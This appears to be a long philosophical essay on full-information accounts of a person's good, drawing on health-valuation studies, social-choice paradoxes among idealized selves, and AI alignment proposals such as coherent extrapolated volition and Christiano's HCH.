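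Paul is writing about people who must decide before they have lived the life in question. Ruth-Plus could live as a nun first and so avoid the ignorance of the woman in the example. But if Paul is right, Ruth-Plus would have to live that life, and no report about it could substitute for doing so.

### Ranking a life without living it

In a 2006 doctoral thesis defending a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, Anton Tupa denies that a judge needs to know what living a life is like in order to assess it. He thinks an advisor could assess a life flawlessly without adopting its viewpoint, using only propositional knowledge (truths that someone could write down). He finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense".

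As a nun, Ruth spends an afternoon mending altar linen. Ruth-Plus could learn from a report that Ruth was completely content for three hours, wanted to be nowhere else, and never regretted it. If Ruth-Plus lived through the afternoon, she would also learn exactly how the contentment felt. On Tupa's view, she could not tell from that feeling how much the afternoon was worth.

Bykvist reaches a similar conclusion by asking where subjective value comes from. If it depends on how the person will respond, the woman facing Dracula needs to know only whether she would like being a vampire. She may not know that either, but she can estimate the probability from her evidence, as with any ordinary uncertainty. Bykvist points out that Paul herself came to doubt part of the argument. In the book's afterword, she suggests that only some features of an experience may bear on its value, and that a person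 may have met those features elsewhere. Someone who has gone without sleep and been devoted to a vulnerable person may already know roughly enough about parenthood to judge it.

Paul is wary of relying on evidence from other people. She imagines Sally, who has always believed a child would make her happy but stays childless because research suggests she would be better off. Paul calls this choice bizarre and thinks Sally sacrifices her autonomy. Bykvist can't see why, if Sally wanted a child for the happiness she expected and has now learned not to expect it. He seems right about this Sally. She resembles Lonnie, the queasy traveller, when a doctor tells him milk will make him feel worse.

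Ruth's case is harder because she isn't choosing a means to happiness. Suppose Ruth-Plus knows from reliable reports that Ruth would be quietly content as a nun, and often anxious but exhilarated as an actress. She also knows that Ruth would like the two lives about equally. Which life Ruth-Plus wants for Ruth could easily depend on what that contentment and exhilaration are like.

Sobel's reason for informing desires also makes Tupa's position awkward for a full-information theorist. Someone who has never tasted pineapple might choose it because a trustworthy friend says she would enjoy it very much. She then wants the enjoyment, and would be just as happy with any other fruit that came with the same promise. If an informed desire is meant to be a desire for the thing itself, she probably has to taste it. Tupa's claim is much more persuasive about a ranking of lives by how satisfying they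 are, such as Campbell's, because we can learn from a report how satisfied someone was.

### What healthy people get wrong about illness

Illness provides a rough test of whether a life must be lived before it can be judged, because many people live with serious conditions and researchers can ask others to imagine them. Health services also have a practical reason to put numbers on the answers. The usual scale runs from 0, as bad as being dead, to 1, perfect health. One method, the time trade-off, asks a respondent to imagine living ten more years with a condition and say how many of those years she would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. If she would give up two years, she values the condition at 0.8.

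Patients usually give their conditions higher values than other people do. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports time trade-offs made by about 200 patients with this bowel disease and 221 members of the public, using the same descriptions. Patients valued severe disease at 0.73 and the public at 0.65. When the description added active fistulas, which are abnormal channels that open near the anus, the values were 0.69 and 0.59. The two groups hardly differed about the milder versions. We would expect this pattern if the public lacked some knowledge that matters most for severe illness, but also if severe illness had lowered the patients' standards.

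Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to find out which group was mistaken. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure, most of whom spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments through the day and prompted them to rate their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The researchers then asked for several estimates.

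| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Expected for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Expected for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood between dialysis patients and healthy people was small enough to be due to chance, and the study would probably have detected a gap of 0.23 or more. Healthy people expected to be unhappy on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients were fairly happy. The description the healthy people read does not seem to have misled them, because patients who read it expected about the same mood as they reported for their own typical week.

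Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and they might have been the happier ones. But patients who had declined reported an average mood of 0.74 on a short questionnaire from Riis and colleagues. Patients might also put on a brave face or mean something different by "pleasant". *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports tests of both possibilities. People with Parkinson's disease were just as satisfied with their lives when they thought the caller was running a general survey as when the caller mentioned their clinic. In another study, people with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff and a long commute, much as healthy people did, but they placed their own illness higher relative to the rest of the list than healthy people did.

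Healthy people can read a fair description of a life and still be badly wrong about how it feels. But the fact they were missing, that most people on dialysis get used to it, can be stated in a sentence, so their error supports Sobel's premise less than it seems to. Ruth-Plus would know that fact and have the mood data too. Ordinary people can also improve their judgments of a life without living it. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events and considered whether their feelings about them had faded. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or with a leg amputated below the knee.

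Medical staff are a useful comparison because they know a lot about conditions they don't have. Boyd (1990) studied how people valued life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Physicians, like patients who had a colostomy, generally valued this life significantly more highly than patients without a colostomy did. The differences were large enough to matter in a choice between surgery and radiotherapy.

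Staff seem to know less about the details. In *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy‐related problems*, 156 health professionals chose the seven problems, out of seventeen, that they thought harmed patients' quality of life most. Six of the seven problems in an existing score were chosen more often than chance would predict. But 124 professionals chose having to change the bag often, which wasn't in the score, and about half matched patients poorly when they ranked the possible answers by severity. These were different professionals from Boyd's, but the two results together suggest that someone can value a life about as highly as the people living it do while having a rather inaccurate picture of it. That may be good enough for planning treatment, but it is less satisfactory if Ruth-Plus's wants are supposed to be about the convent as it really is.

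### People who have lived both lives

Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, so some people have lived with one, returned to normal bowel function and can compare the two. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients (100 of whom had had a reversal) by mail and 567 members of the public online. They used time trade-offs to measure how each group valued life with a colostomy.

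Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. *Systematic review of health state utility values*, which covers research on colorectal cancer, lists a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients. In a ten-year trade-off, former patients would give up two more years of life than current patients would to be rid of the colostomy.

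If having lived a life were enough to make someone value it as the people living it do, former patients would have agreed with current ones. Studies of illness in general also suggest that past experience is not enough. *The effect of experience of illness on health state valuations* reports that people in poorer health generally place higher values on states of illness, but that past illness makes almost no difference. *The effect of past and present illness experience on health state valuations* found no effect of past illness and some evidence that present illness has an effect.

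At the end of the amnesia version, Ruth-Plus is in much the same position as a former patient. She is no longer a nun and has to say what being one was worth. Sobel expected her later standpoint to affect her answer, and former patients do seem to judge their time as patients from their present standpoint. Loewenstein and Ubel open their paper with a Stefan Zweig character who can hardly judge how happy he used to be, because an experience has since made him expect more from every emotion, though he is sure that he wasn't unhappy.

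Unlike former patients, though, Ruth-Plus has a perfect memory. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may be applying a theory about how a colostomy must have affected their lives, rather than accurately remembering life with one. Perfect recall would correct that mistake, so if this is the whole explanation, the study gives no reason to distrust Ruth-Plus.

The dialysis study shows that ordinary memory can be unreliable even without a change of standpoint. Healthy people whose lives had not changed recalled an average mood of 0.60 for a week in which they had reported 0.83. The patients remembered their own week accurately but apparently misjudged how they would feel if healthy. They were 49 years old on average and had been on dialysis for just over three years, so most had presumably known long periods of good health. Yet they estimated that their average mood would be 1.16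 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported.

Former patients may also have had a worse experience than current patients are having, and be remembering it correctly. In later work, Smith, Ubel and colleagues note that believing one's adversity is temporary could make it harder to adapt. Someone waiting for a reversal may spend months putting up with a colostomy, while a patient who knows hers is permanent learns to live with it. People who found their colostomy unbearable may also have been more eager to have it reversed. A study that followed the same people through the reversal and recorded their moods before and after it could separate these explanations much better than a comparison between groups.

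These results count against the idea that having lived two lives is enough to compare them authoritatively. They don't show that someone who remembered both lives perfectly would still disagree with the people living one of them. Sobel's argument about standpoints implies that she might, but no former patient remembers both lives well enough to test this.

### Whether the view from inside is the right one

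Yudkowsky gives a reason not to automatically side with current patients when they disagree with former ones, even though current patients know the condition at first hand and don't have to remember it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think that heroin was an excellent idea, and he would know the drug from experience far better than he does now. But he doesn't want an AI that acts on his idealized wishes to treat that overpowering motive as a reason to give him heroin. He suggests using his present values to judge his possible future experiences. Those values can include a concern for whether his future self gets what it wants, but he need not want each thing as strongly as that self would.

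The example shows that the person living a life doesn't always rank it correctly, but it is less helpful in deciding when she does. After the evening class, Elena would be very glad to have novels that she doesn't miss now, and hardly anyone would dismiss her opinion as they would the addict's. Yet both acquire a strong taste through experience and then endorse it. We tell the cases apart by what we already think of heroin and novels. If Ruth at nineteen has to decide whether a nun's love of silence is more like the addict's craving or Elena's pleasure in reading, she will decide by her present values, which living in the convent might correct.

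Campbell describes a woman who judges the same kind of life first from outside and then from within. Jackie thinks her marriage is wonderful and doesn't know that her husband has been sleeping with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same situation and finds that woman's life pitiable. When she goes home and discovers the affair, she may decide that her own life isn't pitiable, because she also has friends, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell asks whether she was being impartial after the film or merely cold, and whether she now sees the whole situation better or is protecting herself. A member of the public who imagines having a colostomy is rather like Jackie judging the life in the film, while a current patient is like Jackie judging her own life after she discovers the affair.

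People living with a condition can feel nearly as well as healthy people and still strongly prefer health. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients, whose moods resembled other people's, would give up a median of 18 months out of ten years to be rid of the colostomy. In an earlier study, many dialysis patients were willing to give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

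One explanation is that patients overestimate how much happier they would be, as the figure of 1.16 suggests. Loewenstein and Ubel think the main reason is that people care about things other than mood, such as meaning and what they are able to do. The exercise about fading emotions gives their view some support. It had raised people's ratings of life with a disability, but it had no significant effect on how much of their life they would give up, or how much risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. The people in that study were imagining the conditions, and patients might respond differently, but the result suggests that learning how a life feels can leave a person's preferences about it unchanged. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer what is good for Ruth from how content she is.

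Studies like these can't show whose preference is correct. Healthy people who expected misery on dialysis were wrong about how patients feel, and we can check this by measuring patients' moods. But if a current patient would give up 18 months of life for normal bowel function and a former patient would give up three years, mood data can't show how many months it is really worth.

Each group's judgments may also be distorted. Kahneman (2008) argues that when healthy people say what they would give up to avoid blindness, their answers measure their fear of it. Patients may have lowered their hopes. In *It must be awful for them*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues found that ratings depend partly on how the rater's own health compares with the condition, and they take the disagreement between the groups as a reason to question the objectivity of both. Health authorities still have to choose whose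 ratings to use, and according to *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes*, most national guidelines use the public's values for reasons of democratic legitimacy. That is a reason to let the public decide how to spend its money, but it doesn't imply that the public judges illness more accurately.

Better forecasts would not settle the matter for Ruth. In most of this research, people predict how they will feel, but she also needs to know what she will come to want. To test a forecast of that kind, researchers would have to ask healthy people how many months they would trade if they already had a colostomy, and ask them again once they had one. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether someone who foresees a change in her preferences should go by her present ones alone or defer somewhat to the later ones. Even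 perfect forecasts would leave that question open. Bykvist likewise thinks that transformative choices are difficult mainly because they change our deepest values, and less because we can't know in detail what the new life is like. At nineteen, Ruth could be certain that after ten years as a nun she would want no other life, and still not know how much weight to give that later preference.

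## What follows if a person's idealized selves disagree

If no single mind could fairly compare the convent, the stage and the village school, a defender of full-information accounts could appeal to several fully informed versions of Ruth instead. One might have a nun's outlook, another an actress's and a third a teacher's, and each would know as much as someone with her outlook can. But they may want different lives for Ruth. They can't all be right about which life is best for her, so the account needs a way to resolve their disagreement.

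### Why they might disagree

Sobel's version of this objection, which he calls "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes as she ages, so Ruth idealized at nineteen may not want what Ruth idealized at fifty wants. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He must make an irreversible decision now. He likes the idea but expects that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Learning more about charities might not remove the conflict, because his present and retired selves could agree on every fact and still care about different things. It seems arbitrary to let his self at one particular time decide.

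The way someone learns the facts can also matter. David Velleman argued in 1988, against Brandt, that people can represent the same facts in different ways and that their desires may depend on how they represent them. Don Loeb raised a similar problem in 1995. Ruth could learn about the convent's silence from a timetable, a diary or a recording, all of them accurate. Brandt wanted the information to be as vivid as possible, but these sources make different aspects of the silence vivid, such as one woman's feelings in the diary or the number of hours in the timetable.

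Carlsmith emphasizes the order of learning. In his example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, and soon moves with her to Delaware for her medical residency. There he reads Seneca and spends his evenings with libertarians. His fully informed self would eventually read everything, but reading Seneca first might change what he made of the rest. This is an example of path dependence, in which an idealized self's final values depend on the order or manner in which it learned things.

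Two idealized selves can also use different procedures to resolve conflicts among their attitudes. Ruth thinks people shouldn't waste their talents, but she also feels that applause is a poor thing to live for. A procedure that favours general principles may lead her to a career on the stage, while one that favours her strongest reactions may not.

Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that a person's present desires can support several ideal selves, even if each has full information and reasons perfectly. In Horne's example, Greenie wants health, good relationships and interesting work, and above all to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a marine biologist on a remote island, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. She might also satisfy them equally well by becoming an eco-terrorist who finds the work absorbing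 and loves her comrades. If one ideal self can appreciate all these lives, it gives Greenie no way to choose among them. If appreciating them takes several selves, the biologist and the terrorist will probably find each other repulsive.

### Who chooses the procedure

A theorist could remove much of this disagreement by specifying exactly how to idealize someone, but would then have to justify the specification. Carlsmith considers three kinds of justification, which ignore the person's attitudes, rely on her actual attitudes, or rely on the attitudes she would have once idealized.

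Full information is the best candidate for a standard that ignores Ruth's attitudes, but knowing all the facts doesn't settle how she should weigh devotion against ambition. Carlsmith sees the appeal of the idea that someone with full information has nothing left to learn from the world, and so has no reason to put off a decision. But if Ruth can't work out what to want for its own sake from what she knows now, it is hard to see why she could if she knew everything. The theorist might also require empathy or a calm mood, but Carlsmith asks why judgments made in a calm mood should count for more than those made in a passionate one. Borrowing standards from science doesn't help much either. A preference for simple theories may help physicists find the truth, but on the constitutive use of idealized judgment there is no truth about Ruth's good for that preference to help find. Carlsmith also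 doubts that a fully informed mind has authority just because it developed from the original one, since hardly anyone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would consult a fully informed mind that had developed from the dog's.

The theorist could instead use the procedure that Ruth now endorses, but she may not endorse any single procedure, and her answer may vary with the weather or what she has been reading. Under this option, her views about procedure also have authority over her other attitudes. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want that. Both attitudes are desires, and it is not obvious why the desire about desires should win, though most people would side with it. Ruth would also become infallible about procedure. If she favours a procedure that ends inquiry early and locks in her mistakes, the theorist has to accept the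 result.

We could say that an idealized Ruth wouldn't favour that procedure, but idealizing her requires a procedure, so this is circular. A weaker test would require only that a procedure produce a self who approves of it. Reading the novel that turns people into egoists would pass this test, and several incompatible procedures could pass it too, much as HCH might have more than one self-consistent set of answers. Adding checks leads to a different problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years while ten more check every step, he can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or why they don't get a billion years.

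For someone who wants guidance, relying on her actual attitudes seems to be the option with the fewest drawbacks, as long as she can also change her mind about procedure. If Ruth learns that her way of weighing principles would make her give up something she cherishes, she can count that against the method. This is a sensible way to think, but it doesn't define her good, because her conclusion may depend on which results she happens to consider first.

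### Putting it to a vote

A theorist could instead accept that Ruth has several idealized selves and look for a fair way to combine their views. Horne first considers giving priority to whichever self keeps the most of a person's present values. That self would seem less like a stranger, but it is unclear whether to measure this by the number of values kept, their strength or how long the person has held them. Horne also thinks this proposal rests on a misunderstanding of idealizing. The reason to idealize was that people's present values might need correcting, so keeping more of those values gives a self no special authority.

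A vote would treat the selves equally. Suppose they rank the lives like this, from best to worst:

- The nun: convent, stage, school.
- The actress: stage, school, convent.
- The teacher: school, convent, stage.

Two of Ruth's three idealized selves prefer the convent to the stage, two prefer the stage to the school, and two prefer the school to the convent. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each self's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that this can happen. Whichever life Ruth chooses, most of her idealized selves would prefer a particular alternative.

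Now suppose they vote on two lives first, then between the winner and the remaining life. If they start with the convent and the stage, the convent wins but then loses to the school. If they start with the stage and the school, the stage wins but then loses to the convent. If they start with the school and the convent, the school wins but then loses to the stage. The life left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose Ruth's life for her.

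Under the Borda count, each self gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third, so all three lives tie at three points. No procedure that uses only these rankings and treats all the selves and all the lives alike can pick a winner, although Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure could overcome the technical problems. Replacing convent with stage, stage with school and school with convent throughout gives the same three rankings, so any argument for one life is an equally good argument for the other two.

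Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in the mid-twentieth century. It concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings of at least three options into one overall ranking. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No individual's preferences always decide the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the individuals order those two.

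Pettigrew applies these conditions to one person's past, present and future selves, and drops the last one. If the nun ranks several other lives between the convent and the stage, that is some evidence that she strongly prefers the convent to the stage, but under the last condition we would have to ignore it. In elections, using such evidence encourages people to misreport their rankings. Pettigrew thinks this matters less for a person's selves, because we are combining their actual preferences, not ballots they have filled in.

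But a ranking is a poor guide to strength of preference, so Pettigrew averages how much each self values each option. We can do the same for Ruth with invented numbers. Adding the numbers puts the lives in the same order as averaging them.

| | Convent | Stage | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Actress | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Teacher | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Total if we halve the nun's numbers | 11 | 13 | 12.5 |

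The convent comes first, and the circle disappears. But if the nun's numbers are high only because she feels everything intensely, perhaps we should halve them, which would put the stage first and the convent last. The method therefore requires a common scale for different selves. Arrow doubted that we could guarantee a common scale for different people, but Pettigrew argues that one is possible for the selves of a single person.

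We also have to decide how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values, but police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. Pettigrew thinks Aneri should weigh both considerations, which she can't do if she always defers to one self. This is plausible as advice about how to decide but less satisfying as a definition of her good, because whoever chose the weights would help determine which career was good for her.

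### Letting each self judge her own life

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single standpoint from which to judge all of a person's possible lives. In one of his examples, a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. An unmarried woman could instead prefer whichever life she doesn't choose. If she marries, she will adopt exacting ideals of marriage and wish she were single. If she doesn't, her standards will stay lower and she will wish she had married.

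Full information would help if she wanted to be married only on condition that she would still want it afterwards. She could then see that she wouldn't, and lose interest. But Bykvist points out that ideals don't usually come with this condition. Someone who wants to be honest may want this even for a future in which she no longer cares about honesty. So a person's fully informed selves can still disagree if they have different ideals.

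Bykvist shows that a plausible principle for comparing two lives can also lead to a circle. The principle implies that if Ruth would prefer the convent to the stage whether she became a nun or an actress, the convent is better for her. Suppose we reassign the three rankings above, so that the nun has the teacher's ranking, the actress has the nun's, and the teacher has the actress's. Now the nun and the actress both prefer the convent to the stage, the actress and the teacher both prefer the stage to the school, and the teacher and the nun both prefer the school to the convent.

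Bykvist proposes asking how much Ruth would favour each life if she were leading it, and then comparing the answers. This uses only the diagonal of the table, where the nun gives the convent 10, the actress gives the stage 8 and the teacher gives the school 7. The actress's opinion of the convent doesn't matter, because if Ruth enters the convent she will never become that actress.

Bykvist supports this with a case in which someone would hate both of two lives if she led the first, and love both if she led the second. Whichever life she leads, she doesn't prefer either one, so a theory based only on her comparative preferences implies that they are equally good. Bykvist seems clearly right that the second is better for her, since she would love it while living it and would hate the first while living that.

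Bykvist's method still needs a common scale, since halving the nun's numbers would put the convent last on the diagonal too. It also favours lives that make people devoted to them, including by brainwashing. Bykvist excludes such cases by counting only attitudes that are already suitably rational, autonomous and authentic. But someone has to decide which of the nun's attitudes qualify, which brings back Carlsmith's question about procedure.

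### Choosing a trustee

Horne rejects voting mainly because it could alienate people from its results. Most people could never work out how their ideal selves would vote, and might not care even if they were told. The selves in the majority might also have incompatible reasons for supporting the same option. Horne thinks this defeats the purpose of basing someone's reasons on her own desires.

He proposes that the actual person should do what one of her ideal selves would advise, namely the one she would choose to become if she knew about all of them. He compares this self to a trustee, who looks after someone's interests without taking orders from her. People already think a little like this when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

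Horne defends giving the final say to the actual person, which may seem odd because her ignorance made idealizing necessary. Horne argues that this person chooses only among selves who have full information and coherent values, so any choice she makes is rationally permissible. She need not choose the self most like her. Greenie, for example, might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this was what she had been searching for all along.

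This would give Ruth some authority over her idealized selves and so make them less alien. But Horne's solution works only if there is a definite fact about which self she would choose. Her choice could easily depend on whether she meets the nun or the actress first, and on how vividly each describes her life. Horne admits that nobody could really know about all her possible ideal selves, and even if Ruth did, she would have to understand what it is like to be each of them. If the perspective-loss objection is sound, she can't do this fairly. The proposal is more convincing as a description of how Ruth might responsibly make up her mind.

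### A parliament of selves

Disagreement among the selves matters less if we consult them only as evidence. Yudkowsky's proposal for advanced AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), uses idealized judgment to guide action. According to the Arbital entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI following CEV would do what people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would do so only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wants agreed.

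In 2013, Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections to ideal advisors also apply to CEV for a single person. They considered simulating many versions of that person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and would vote and trade with one another to reach a single decision. No member would have to live several lives and recover the memories, so the parliament would also avoid Sobel's worries about amnesia.

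But no member would have led every life, so members might misjudge the lives they hadn't led. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this could be fatal to a definition of what is good for someone, but a tool for finding out what is good for her only has to be accurate enough for the AI to produce a future worth living in. They also warn that choosing members at random might be a bad idea, because the mad would hold a majority if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her mad.

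Muehlhauser and Williamson don't show that a parliament would make few errors, or that its errors would be harmless. If the agenda determines the result, we learn very little about Ruth from the vote, however sane the members are. Trading could help, because a member who cares a lot about one question can give up influence over other questions. But if the only question is which of three lives Ruth should lead, the members have less to trade, though they could agree to a lottery or look for a mixture of the lives.

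The outcome of trading also depends on what happens if the members can't agree. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one version of Bostrom's parliament, in which a randomly chosen member dictates the result if the members fail to agree. Suppose that one in a hundred of Ruth's extrapolated selves hates her and would give her a life worth −100, on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and the best life is worth 1. Without a deal, the other members face a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of at most 1, for an expected value of at most −0.01. They would do better to let the hateful member have its way on everything else in return for a promise not to hurt her, so its threat could matter more than what the other ninety-nine want.

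### Whether the disagreement matters

Carlsmith allows that idealized selves might eventually converge, even if they learn things in different orders and follow different procedures. But neither he nor Bykvist gives much reason to expect this from full information alone. Convergence could also happen for a bad reason. Carlsmith imagines an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it. Those versions would then agree more because of the idea's pull than because of anything about him.

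A person's idealized selves may still agree about what to rule out. Carlsmith thinks that few if any of his plausible idealized selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so he can confidently avoid that even if they disagree about everything else. The Arbital entry takes a similar approach to groups. If people's extrapolated wishes all include not being destroyed by an AI to make paperclips, but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and let people choose their own toppings.

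Unlike majority rule, unanimity can't produce a circle. If all of Ruth's selves prefer the convent to the stage and the stage to the school, they must all prefer the convent to the school. Bykvist's principle led to a circle only because each comparison used a different pair of selves. In the original example, though, the selves don't unanimously prefer any life to any other, so unanimity can't help Ruth choose among the three. One added self can also break unanimity. If she has come to love eating bricks, the selves no longer all reject that life. To exclude her, we have to say which selves count, and Carlsmith's three options each have a drawback.

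Some of the lives may be incomparable, in which case the selves' failure to agree is not a defect. Horne says that some philosophers welcome this latitude. Joseph Raz, for instance, thinks that people usually have several reasonable options. This is a good reply on behalf of full-information accounts, since a theory of Ruth's good need not rank the convent against the stage if neither is better for her. Calling the two lives incomparable is also different from calling them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly warmer cell would make the convent the better choice, and it is hard to believe that this would settle the matter for Ruth.

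But disagreement doesn't always mean that the lives are incomparable. If Ruth-Plus wants the convent after reading a diary and the stage after reading a timetable, the difference may only reflect how the information was presented. Someone who uses her preferences as evidence of what is good for Ruth can treat the difference as noise and ask her again in other ways. A theorist who defines Ruth's good as what Ruth-Plus wants has to either say which presentation counts or accept that neither life is better for Ruth, just because Ruth-Plus responds differently to a diary and a timetable.

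## Whether a tree of consulting humans could grasp the lives it compares

Ruth has so many idealized selves partly because "full information" doesn't specify who tells her what, or in what order. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, described a much more specific idealization called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Everyone in it is the same ordinary person, who gets help by asking copies of herself, and none of them is fully informed.

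### How the tree answers a question

Suppose that Ruth, at nineteen, has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she were asked it and had the same machine to help her. The machine therefore behaves like a copy of Ruth with a machine, which behaves like another such copy, and so on. This makes a tree, with Ruth at the top, the copies she consults below her, and the copies they consult below them.

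The tree gets work done only if the questions become easier on the way down, because a question that every copy passed on unchanged would never be answered. A copy should answer if she can, and otherwise split the question into simpler ones, wait for the answers and combine them. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that studied such arrangements, uses the example of 351 × 5,019. The person at the top might ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, then add the remaining 5,019 herself. That gives 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669, and neither copy has to know what her answer is for.

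Christiano called HCH the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems. It is more precise than Ruth-Plus, because nobody knows what a person with full information would be like. With HCH, if we fix how long each copy may think, how much she may read and how many levels the tree has, we have a fairly definite question about how a real person would behave. Without a limit on the number of levels, questions could lead back to themselves, and several different sets of answers could fit the definition. In one of them, every answer might be a message that persuades whoever reads it to repeat it. Anyone using the unlimited version has to find a way to rule out such cases.

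Nobody has built HCH, because no machine can imitate a person perfectly. AI researchers use HCH as an ideal that a trained system might approximate.

In the original version, a copy is gone once she has answered. A later version, strong HCH, lets a member ask the same copy further questions. The member can also give other members a pointer, a label that lets them reach that copy themselves. Pointers work for documents too. As Ought explains, someone asked to summarize a book could look at the first few sentences and pass on the rest without reading it.

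### A billion people with a day each

Imagine a tree with ten levels, in which each member has one day to think and can ask ten questions. The number of people in it is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

Together the tree's members have about three million years to think, enough for some 76,000 stays of forty years (about 14,600 days) in a convent. But no member thinks for more than a day, and nine in ten are on the bottom level, where they have no one to consult.

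One copy's day of work can build on another's. The time a copy spends waiting for an answer doesn't count toward her day, so she can read one answer before deciding what to ask next, and so can every copy below her. In principle, the tree could pursue a single line of thought for far longer than a human lifetime. However, when a copy's day ends, everything she has learned is lost except what she wrote down.

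Participants in an online discussion of HCH disagreed about how much such a tree could do. One guessed that a tree of this size could get from no calculus to general relativity, while another pointed out that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

In a relay experiment that Ben Goldhaber ran with Ought's help in 2018, programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical problems, each starting from the notes and code that earlier players had left. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of work altogether. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 people, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it. The players were inexperienced, nobody rigorously compared them with people working alone, and a day is much longer than ten minutes. But Ruth's copies could pass on mistakes in the same way.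 If an early copy writes that the sisters are content when they are only resigned, the copies who rely on her summary may have no reason to doubt it.

### Reporting a life or living it

Philosophers don't seem to have applied Sobel's or Rosati's objections to HCH, but the perspective-loss objection carries over quite directly. Suppose Ruth asks the tree whether to want a life in the convent or on the stage. Some members have to find out what each life would be like for her, either by reading about it or by living it.

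If the copies only read about convent life, HCH is a version of the report model. If Sobel is right that descriptions leave out something important about some lives, adding readers doesn't help, because every copy is a nineteen-year-old who has never been a nun. The tree is also at a disadvantage compared with Ruth-Plus, who could read every diary in the convent herself. A copy can read a memoir in a day, but she has to rely on other copies' summaries of forty years of diaries.

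The alternative is to change the rules so that one copy can spend forty years in the convent and another can spend them on the stage. By fifty-nine, the nun and the actress have become idealized selves who may want different lives for Ruth, and someone still has to compare what they have learned. They can pass it on only in writing, so the Ruth who reads their letters is relying on reports again. Giving her their memories instead would be the amnesia version of the experiential model. She would then have to judge both lives from a single later standpoint, which Sobel thought she couldn't do fairly.

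Strong HCH improves on letters because Ruth can interview the nun. A diary contains only what its author thought worth recording, but Ruth could ask whether the nun ever misses having an audience, or what she does when she can't pray. She would learn a lot this way, but nothing that words can't convey, and forty years might have changed what the nun means by "lonely" or "content". Copies who have been apart for only a day are much less likely to misunderstand one another.

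HCH avoids some of the problems with the other methods. Each copy starts fresh, so the one who reads about the convent hasn't just spent forty years acting, or even an afternoon reading about acting. Nobody has to recover the memories of thousands of lives, which Sobel worried would drive the advisor insane. But whoever makes the final comparison has no memory of either life.

### How much the copies can do with reports

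A defender of HCH can reply that people judge lives from testimony all the time. The people in a tree of this size could read all the research on dialysis, for example, and would probably learn that most patients get used to it. This reply is good if Ruth wants to know how satisfying each life would be, but less good if her choice depends on what each kind of satisfaction is like.

HCH also has an answer to Rosati's worry that an advisor who could appreciate very different lives would have no character of her own. Nobody in the tree needs incompatible traits, because every copy who hasn't been sent off to live a life has Ruth's own character. Full-information theorists struggled to choose a character for the advisor without assuming a view about which lives are good, a problem HCH avoids by using the character Ruth already has.

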